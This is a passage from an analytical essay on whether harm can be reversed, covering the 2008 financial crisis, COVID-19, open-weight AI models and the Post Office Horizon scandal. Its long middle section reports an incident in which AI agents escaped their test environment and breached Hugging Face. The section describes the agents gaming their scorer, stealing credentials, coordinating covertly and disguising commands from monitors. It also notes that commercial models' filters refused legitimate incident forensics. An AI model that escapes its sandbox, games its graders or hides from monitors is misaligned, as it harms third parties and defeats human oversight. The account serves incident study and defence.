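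Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting each country's trend for factors such as credit growth, and their figures of 85% and 60% include that adjustment. Cerra and colleagues used an unadjusted trend line for 2000–2008 and got shares only about five percentage points higher. The boom therefore seems to account for only a few of the countries below trend, though it may account for more of the size of their shortfalls. The shortfall in machines and buildings also extended beyond construction, where a correction was due.

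Other slow changes are harder to rule out. US productivity growth had weakened before 2008, and China's growth was slowing for domestic reasons. Comparing countries that had a banking crisis with those that didn't helps, because a worldwide slowdown would affect both groups. In 2011–13, the crisis countries were on average 4 percentage points further below trend than the rest. An expected slowdown could also help bring on a crisis, and Cerra and colleagues accept that earlier work could not exclude this. The loss was probably real, but smaller than a simple extrapolation of the boom years suggests.

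Economists call such a loss permanent when the data show no return to the old path of output. The fall to a lower path is not strictly irreversible, because better policy or a new technology could still lift an economy back to the old one. But the output that people failed to produce in 2010 and the years they spent out of work cannot be recovered.

### Saving the functions instead of the bank

Governments rescued banks in 2008 because people needed the services the banks provided. After the crisis, governments tried to preserve those services without having to save the banks themselves. In October 2011, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, adopted a standard for *resolution*, the orderly handling of a failing financial firm. The current edition, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), is meant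 to keep a failing firm's vital economic functions going without making taxpayers cover the firm's losses.

Suppose the imaginary bank owes $60 million to depositors and $32 million to bondholders, and its mortgages lose $20 million of their value. Under a resolution regime, the authority takes control of the bank. The shareholders lose their whole $8 million and the bondholders lose $12 million. The authority moves the deposits, with enough good mortgages to back them, to another bank or a temporary one, so customers can still pay their rent on Monday morning. The old bank ceases to exist, and its payment services can continue without it only if another institution can run them.

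In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress also narrowed the emergency powers that the FDIC had used widely in 2008. The FDIC can now use the systemic exception only for failed banks that it has already taken over as receiver. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress wanted to rule out another broad programme under that exception but set up a separate procedure for future debt guarantees.

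### Permanent loss and the capacity to correct

An AI shock could follow the same course as the 2008 crisis. Responders might contain it within weeks and growth might return, but the country could still be poorer for decades than it would otherwise have been, because firms had cancelled investment or workers had lost their skills.

Despite the output lost after 2008, people could still act on what they had learned. Regulators wrote new rules, legislatures changed the law, and voters could replace the governments that had been in charge. Lock-in would remove that ability, possibly without causing any loss at first.

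Two hypothetical countries both grow 2% a year. Country A permanently loses 8% of its output but can still change its laws and its leaders. Country B loses no output but comes under a ruler whom nobody can remove. Both then adopt the same bad policy, which cuts growth to 1.5%. Country A repeals it almost at once, and Country B never does. After about 17 years Country B is poorer, and it falls further behind every year after that. The numbers are invented, and they don't measure the say in government that Country B's people lost on the first day.

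An economic loss can weaken a country's ability to correct its mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that government debt in the median country rose from 36% of annual output just before the crisis to 52% in 2018. Countries whose debts had grown less before 2008 came through the crisis better. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the long slump may help explain why many people lost faith in existing institutions and established parties. A country that is poorer, deeper in debt and distrustful of its institutions can still correct its mistakes, but it may be less able to resist someone who offers to make its decisions for it.

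## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: an AI incident that was contained

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a long task on its own. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was using these agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. They left their test environment, reached the internet and took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face had rebuilt the affected machines by 16 July, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

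After the crisis, as in 2008, the people in charge could still act on what they had learned. Events since July give some evidence of how well one company did so while its models kept getting more capable.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

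METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the company's investigation or repairs, so most public information about the response comes from Hugging Face and from the *Incident Technical Report* that OpenAI published on 26 August.

### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through a shared internal server, and an OpenAI team notices some of the activity around this time |
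| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but OpenAI lets the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds the server compromised, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
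| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model behind most of the attack, and related models |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra, its next major model |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
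| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after another agent gains internet access |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes that training |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

### The repair that failed in July

OpenAI had already gone through one round of incident response before the attack on Hugging Face. When the monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test the agents were taking. They saw that agents were passing messages through the shared server, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server crashed on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they brought up a rebuilt server without the weakness the agents had used, and testing resumed on 7 July.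 Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

This repair would have been reasonable after an ordinary intrusion, but here the agents had caused the harm, and OpenAI had put them back to work. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the server to reach the internet and one another. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings, and that this behaviour grew more common during one of the training runs. Such a tendency is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so replacing the server did not remove it.

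On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. This did not require a malicious program to keep running in the meantime, so a search for one would have found nothing. Gruetzemacher's warning about dormant copies of a hostile system applies, in a milder form, to stored keys.

### How Hugging Face recovered

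Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to sort through security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it verified that its software packages were clean. It therefore had a trustworthy reference state to rebuild from. If the agents had altered popular models, anyone who downloaded them might have needed to recover as well.

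Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. A response plan that relied on the commercial models would have failed even though the models were undamaged. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

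Finding out who was responsible took longer. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

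The agents went from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. That left little time to respond, but Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. NotPetya encrypted Maersk's machines in about an hour. Agents with this much access and a destructive aim might have left Hugging Face searching for a single surviving copy, as Maersk had to.

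### Switching off the agents

OpenAI could remove the source of the breach because the agents ran on its own computers. The agents had placed scripts, keys and stolen data on other companies' services, but OpenAI's report does not describe any copy of the model itself leaving the company.

Even so, the shutdown was slow. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. The next day responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and cut off outbound network access. OpenAI also began rebuilding the compromised systems. By 23 July staff had reported that every use of that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version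 still running.

By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for more than two weeks. It ended on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act, so OpenAI's shutdown did not stop it, though the shutdown did prevent further attacks. Hugging Face's defenders deserve some of the credit for ending the attack, but METR found that many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and it does not know why.

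### What nobody could take back

The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face, along with private data belonging to some of its users. Hugging Face could replace the stolen passwords and keys, so that loss could be undone with enough work. OpenAI could delete the copies on its computers, though Hugging Face would have to trust OpenAI to find them all.

Agents also copied rows from private datasets into public ones, and posted a private archive of cybersecurity test material in five encrypted pieces. Any copies that strangers made before the files came down cannot be recalled, and nobody may ever know whether they exist.

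OpenAI also expects criminals and other attackers to imitate what the agents did. Hugging Face can fix the flaws in its own systems, but it cannot make people forget that this kind of attack works.

### The training pauses

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models it planned to release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted on 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

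The breach was only one reason OpenAI slowed the release of Astra. The company had also found signs that Astra, which took no part in the attack, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had slowed one of its own models over such concerns. In February, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause.

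Before resuming, OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring of models' actions and reasoning. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

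The September pause was shorter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days but did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some escaped and reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. The company said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

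All these pauses met the fifth condition, since OpenAI could lift them whenever it chose. But OpenAI also decided when lifting them was safe. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

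### The Medicare portal and late detection

On 18 June 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The developer learned of the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges unauthorised access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The Medicare portal may be one of these.

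In NIST's cycle, containment, eradication and recovery begin only after somebody detects the incident. Unless the Australian government noticed the access independently, it lost 84 days in which it could have closed the route, checked its records and warned anyone affected. The developer knew about the access for the last 10 to 40 of those days, depending on when in August it found out, before it told the government.

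An agency can also lose evidence during a delay of this length. If it kept its access logs for 60 days, its oldest log on 10 September would date from 12 July, and its June logs would be gone. If it kept them for 90 days, it would have six days left to save the relevant ones.

Detection is harder when two organisations each hold part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see an attack but not who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know there was a victim. A victim that missed the attack would depend entirely on the developer to notice and disclose it. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, carrying a Reuters report, notes that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after outside researchers found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework in which it promises to disclose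 incidents even when their significance is uncertain.

The developer's records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. If agents became better at disguising commands, responders might not know which systems to clean.

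### Whether OpenAI learned in time

OpenAI has called the breach a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). There is a good case that it was survivable and instructive, since Hugging Face recovered within days and both companies published detailed accounts that others can use. OpenAI also built a new test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

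These are the company's own tests, however, designed after it knew what had gone wrong. The September incident came less than three weeks after it published the results. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was one of the improvements OpenAI had claimed for the previous version of Astra. It evidently did not carry over, although OpenAI caught the problem before release.

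California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a harsher view, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given what OpenAI knew about its models and test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports part of that charge, since OpenAI's own report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. The state's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of breaking consumer protection law and creating a public nuisance. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

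OpenAI seems to have improved its response faster than its prevention. In June its staff let a test continue after an alert, whereas in September the company paused training across its most capable models because of one agent. But its safeguards had failed again, and its own agents then found further ways out. The lessons of July probably made the September incident smaller but came too late to prevent it.

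### Eighty incidents without a disaster

California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. None of the incidents described so far has caused permanent harm on a large scale. If each of 80 incidents had a 1% chance of causing such harm, the chance of avoiding it in all of them would be about 45%. At 3%, it would be about 9%. The record therefore makes a high risk per incident unlikely, but 80 incidents are too few to distinguish a 1% risk from none. Most of the incidents also involved older models, and the risk may rise as models become more capable.

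The Hugging Face breach shows that responders can recover when the agents run on their developer's computers and are pursuing a test score. It is much weaker evidence that responders could recover if the agents had copied themselves elsewhere or were trying to avoid being switched off. OpenAI took more than a week to find every running version of a model on machines it owned. If the model had been running on other people's machines in several countries, OpenAI would have needed the owners' cooperation or a court order before it could start searching.

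## COVID-19 and published model weights: hazards that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could switch off its agents, but nobody can remove a virus that has spread around the world or an AI model whose weights strangers have downloaded, so the second condition for restoration fails in both cases. People can still recover if they make the source of the harm much less harmful, which is how the COVID-19 emergency ended. Whether they could do the same with a dangerous published model depends largely on how much time they have and whether defending takes fewer resources than attacking.

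### How health workers stopped SARS

SARS, a severe lung disease, emerged in China in November 2002 and reached 26 countries. Although there was no vaccine or specific treatment, it had stopped spreading by July 2003, after 8,098 reported cases and 774 deaths. *Can we contain the COVID-19 outbreak with the same measures* (Wilder-Smith, Chiew and Lee, 2020) credits this success to finding patients early, isolating them and quarantining the people they had met. In Toronto, officials investigated 2,132 possible cases and identified 23,103 contacts for quarantine, about 11 for each possible case.

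These measures work against some diseases and not others. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, showed that the outcome depends mainly on two numbers. The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is how many people one case infects on average when nobody is immune and nobody intervenes. The other number, θ, is the share of those infections that happen before the infecting person has symptoms, or without that person ever having any. If health workers isolate a fraction ε of patients as soon as symptoms appear, each case infects on average

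R = R₀ × (1 − ε × (1 − θ))

people, and the outbreak dies out if R is below 1. With perfect isolation (ε = 1) the condition becomes θ < 1/R₀. In other words, each patient must infect fewer than one person, on average, before falling ill.

SARS met this condition easily. Fraser and colleagues estimated that R₀ was 2 to 4 in Hong Kong and that θ was below 11%, since patients became most infectious several days after they fell ill. If R₀ is 3 and θ is 11%, then with perfect isolation each patient infects an average of 0.33 people, so 1,000 cases lead to 330, then 109, then 36. But if health workers isolate only three-quarters of patients, R rises to almost 1 and the outbreak barely shrinks. Delayed isolation also raises R, because infections between the first symptoms and isolation count towards θ.

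### Why the same measures failed against COVID-19

The COVID-19 virus is closely related to the SARS virus, and early estimates of its R₀ were similar. The important difference was when patients were infectious. *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2* puts R₀ at about 2.19 and finds that 53% of a typical patient's infectiousness comes before symptoms. Isolating patients once symptoms appear can stop the spread only if that share is below 1/R₀, or 46%. At 53%, even perfect isolation from the onset of symptoms would leave each patient infecting an average of 1.16 people.

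If an outbreak began with 1,000 cases and spread at that rate, the tenth round of infection would have about 4,400 cases. Without isolation, it would have about 2.5 million. Isolation alone could greatly slow the epidemic but could not end it.

Quarantining contacts might have closed the remaining gap if health workers had known whose contacts to trace. But 81% of the confirmed patients in an early Chinese survey had mild disease or less severe pneumonia, and Wilder-Smith and colleagues warned that surveillance would miss many such people. COVID-19 was also already spreading through cities, whereas SARS had spread mainly inside hospitals, where staff could watch for it. More than 5 million people left Wuhan in the days before its lockdown. In March 2020, Wilder-Smith and colleagues still urged governments to continue containment, but also told them to consider moving to mitigation, or limiting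 the damage from a disease that continues to spread.

### How vaccinators eradicated smallpox

An established disease can still be eradicated. Smallpox had circulated for centuries before its eradication, which *Planning for smallpox outbreaks* (Ferguson, Keeling and colleagues, 2003) dates to 1979. It infected only humans, so it could not return from animals once vaccinators had stopped it spreading between people. Most patients developed a distinctive rash that made them easy to find. The vaccine gave long-lasting protection and often worked even when given a few days after exposure.

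The vaccine was very useful because isolation alone might not have stopped smallpox. Fraser and colleagues put smallpox's R₀ between 4 and 10 and its θ between 0 and 20%. At the top of both ranges, each patient would still infect two people even with perfect isolation. That number falls below one if more than half of the people a patient would have infected are immune. In this example, that level of immunity would not be enough without isolation.

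Early recognition also helped contain smallpox. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a review of outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War, found that nearly all stayed small when the first patient had typical symptoms and doctors recognised them early. When nobody recognised the first case, outbreaks in the community could last several rounds of infection, even though the disease spread slowly.

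COVID-19 vaccines protect well against severe illness but only briefly against infection, and the virus also infects animals such as deer and mink. Eradication is therefore impossible with current tools, but it may become possible if a future vaccine blocks infection for much longer.

### How the COVID-19 emergency ended

In May 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) ended the international emergency it had declared in January 2020. The virus was still circulating, but vaccination and earlier infections had made a typical infection far less dangerous. Most countries had therefore recovered without eliminating the virus or returning to the conditions of 2019.

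That recovery came too late for millions of people. By May 2023, countries had reported almost seven million deaths to WHO, which believed the true toll was several times higher. Regulators first authorised a fully tested vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Anyone who avoided infection until then had a much better chance of surviving it.

Containment could save lives even where it had no prospect of eliminating the virus, because it could delay infections until people were vaccinated. New Zealand used border closures and lockdowns to keep the virus largely out until most of its adults had been vaccinated, and later lifted these restrictions. It had one of the lowest death rates among rich countries.

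### Why nobody can withdraw open weights

A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives other people a file they can run without contacting the company again. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains that the developer then loses these options permanently. Developers can train a model to decline harmful requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

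The best-known early example was the leak of Meta's LLaMA models. In February 2023 Meta offered the models' weights to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online as a torrent. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not delete those on private computers. LLaMA was weak by today's standards and the leak is not known to have caused a disaster, but a more dangerous model would have been just as hard to recall.

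Deleting copies of a published model is much less effective than isolating people infected with a virus. Isolating 99% of infectious patients prevents nearly all the infections they would have caused. If 10,000 people hold a copy of a model and the authorities delete 99% of the copies, 100 remain, and any one of them can be used to replace the other 9,900. Weights are more like the smallpox samples that the United States and Russia still keep in laboratory freezers, since a file can survive on a disk without anyone running it, just as a frozen sample can survive without infecting anyone. However, WHO inspects the two smallpox laboratories, while nobody has a list of the disks that hold a model's weights.

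This permanence also has benefits. During the July breach, Hugging Face could not lose access to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because of someone else's safety filter or business decision. A company that depends on AI can use a stored copy of an open model as a reference state.

A published model may also become less dangerous with age. If software companies repair every flaw the model can find, the file still exists but is of little use for hacking. Help with making a biological weapon would not go out of date so quickly, because immunizing people takes longer than patching software.

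### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models are usually closed, and open models match them some months later. This lag gives defenders time to use a new capability, or at least prepare for it, before everyone has it without safeguards. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the lag in *Open-weight models*. A separate estimate by Lyptus Research appears in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

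| Source of estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it is based on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

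It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's newer range is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's October result is at the top of the newer range. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, in which case a measured lag of four months could be nearly eight. It acknowledges that private tests may overstate the gap if outside companies host the open models poorly.

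The lag also does not show how large the next advance will be. Epoch AI found that four months corresponded to about 8 points on its general capability index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its measured lag could not predict whether open models would match them. If open models did match them six or seven months later, defenders would have had until October or November to prepare for an unusually large change.

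### The case for resilience

If dangerous capabilities will spread within months anyway, it may be better to prepare for them than to try to stop them. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the worldview behind this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. The Knight First Amendment Institute published both pieces.

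Their main objection to restricting access is that it is "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Nuclear controls have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, since the basic techniques are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. A cheaper way to train models could defeat all the restrictions at once, and the damage would be worse if a country had relied on them and neglected its other defences. Narayanan argues in a set of slides that restriction makes shocks more sudden when they occur.

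Resilience means spreading defences across many organisations. When computer worms first appeared, teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their software automatically and getting better at distributing fixes, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they became mainly defensive tools because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. In biology, laboratories and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures help whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed one or no AI at all.

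Restrictions also tend to expand. If chip controls gain only a few months, a government that wants more time has to license models, ban open weights and perhaps limit what researchers can publish. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. A government with permanent control over what people may build and publish could entrench itself more easily, so expanding restrictions could increase the risk of lock-in.

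Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that resilience also makes economic sense. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected. Jackson expects AI to cause such accidents regularly, so a country's gain from AI will depend on how much is left after it pays for them.

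In his example, the country that comes second in the AI race has 5% lower costs. To use invented figures, suppose that Country A gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $98 billion to accidents and misuse, for a net gain of $2 billion. Country B adopts the same AI three years later but loses only $93.1 billion a year, for a net gain of $6.9 billion. Country B's cumulative net gain overtakes Country A's about 15 months after Country B adopts the AI.

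Jackson's practical advice follows from expecting failures. People should keep some money in an account that their AI agents cannot reach. Companies should limit how many actions an agent can take in an hour, so that one mistaken parts order does not become thousands. Power companies and emergency services should be able to operate without AI. Most of these measures work even when nobody yet knows who caused the incident, as at Hugging Face in July.

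### Whether defenders have enough time

The argument for resilience is strongest when defenders can finish preparing before the capability becomes widely available. Suppose an open model matches a new closed model after 150 days. Defenders get access to the closed model on day 30, spend 30 days finding flaws with it, and wait another 30 for software companies to write repairs. A bank that installs the repairs in 10 days is safe by day 100. A hospital that needs 120 days, because it must check that its scanners still work, is not safe until day 210. For the last 60 days, attackers have an open model that can find the same flaws.

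Doubling the lag to 300 days would also protect the hospital. But if the hospital had nobody to install repairs, no delay would help, and the money would be better spent on staff. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much extra delay governments can get, what they must give up for it and whether anyone will use it.

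Repairs can also alert attackers. The Firefox web browser has public source code, so anyone can see its developers' repairs before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Even a defender with months of warning about the model might have only days between publishing a repair and facing an attack based on it. The obvious remedy is to get updates to users faster, which is easier for a browser that updates itself than for a hospital scanner.

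### Whether defence is cheaper than attack

A software repair that costs $100,000 to develop and goes automatically to 100 million browsers costs a tenth of a cent per browser. It may also stop an attack that cost the attacker $1,000 from working anywhere. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) reports a similar argument from Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

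Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls that overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Both are probably right, but about different targets. Delangue's point holds for widely shared software that somebody maintains, but not for an old system that only one hospital uses, because that hospital has to pay for the whole repair.

Open models also make attempts cheaper for everyone. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier, cost $12.50. An attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts for the same money. Defenders could also run about 45 times as many checks, but only if they have people to act on the results.

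Individual organisations may also spend too little on defence. Jackson writes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worried that companies would not protect themselves if a careless partner could still expose them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies, legislatures and companies to work together, which the US government is not good at. In practice, this weakens their case against restriction, because a government that fails to build distributed defences may have no other option.

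### Losses that come before the lesson

Adaptation usually requires people to suffer some harm and survive to learn from it. Jackson assumes that people will survive to learn when he compares the two countries, because he adds up gains and losses over many years. He sets the most extreme scenarios aside and says his paper is not an argument against prevention.

A pandemic started with AI's help would be much harder to adapt to than a wave of hacking. The fastest COVID-19 vaccine took 11 months, so a warning period of four to seven months is too short to develop one, and developers could not begin until they knew which pathogen to target. That period would still leave time to stockpile masks, improve ventilation and tighten the screening of DNA orders. But screening is a restriction at a chokepoint, so Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for biology depend partly on controlling access to materials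 rather than models.

They also reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI abilities increase very suddenly. If they are right, each new open model will be a moderate step beyond one that people have already learned to handle. But in a fast takeoff, a few months' lag could separate a manageable model from one that overwhelms existing defences, and models able to spread themselves would leave even less time.

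A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is has a reason to wait, because it can publish the weights later if they prove safe but cannot take them back once they are published. One developer's caution achieves little, however, if another publishes a similar model. If five developers each had an 80% chance of holding back such a model, independently of the others, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33%.

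## The Post Office Horizon system and dependence on AI: systems too embedded to switch off

The British Post Office is still running its accounting software, Horizon, in late 2026, although the High Court ruled in 2019 that it was faulty. Unlike a published AI model, which nobody can recall because strangers hold copies, Horizon could be switched off at any time. But the Post Office's 11,500 branches could not trade without it. Most of the reasons why replacing Horizon has taken so long would also apply to AI systems.

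### How software errors became debts

Horizon records each transaction at a branch and calculates how much cash the branch should hold. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to cover any shortfall themselves. If a fault made Horizon record a customer's £2,000 deposit twice, a sub-postmaster with £20,000 in the safe would see £22,000 on the screen, and the Post Office would demand the difference. No money would be missing, but Horizon would hold the only record of how much should be in the safe.

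The Post Office treated many of these shortfalls as theft or fraud. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* reports that more than 900 people were wrongly prosecuted. The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. According to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*, the 2019 judgment found "bugs, errors and defects" in Horizon and a "material risk" that it had caused shortfalls.

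Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024, and the government is paying compensation. But more than 60 people died before getting justice, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*, and the others cannot get back the years they spent in prison or in debt.

After the judgment, the Post Office contained the harm without removing its source. It stopped recovering losses from sub-postmasters unless they agreed to repay. It also added a button to Horizon for disputing a discrepancy, and it now publishes defects that might affect branch accounts. Chris Brocklesby, who led Horizon's replacement until September 2024, described these changes to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) and confirmed that the information used to investigate a discrepancy still comes from Horizon. In July 2024 executives were waiting for their own IT department and Fujitsu,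 which runs most of the system, to confirm that the data was reliable. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* cites a YouGov survey in which more than half of sub-postmasters still had unexplained shortfalls.

### Why replacement kept failing

| Year | What the Post Office did |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Signed the Horizon contract |
| 2013 | Planned to replace Fujitsu with IBM and other suppliers, then abandoned the plan |
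| 2021 | Extended the contract to 2024, with an option to 2025, and announced its own replacement, the New Branch IT system (NBIT) |
| 2023 | Realised that NBIT was seriously late |
| 2025 | Dropped NBIT, sought outside suppliers and announced extensions to 2026 and then 2027 |
| 2026 | Signed contracts with Accenture and two other suppliers |

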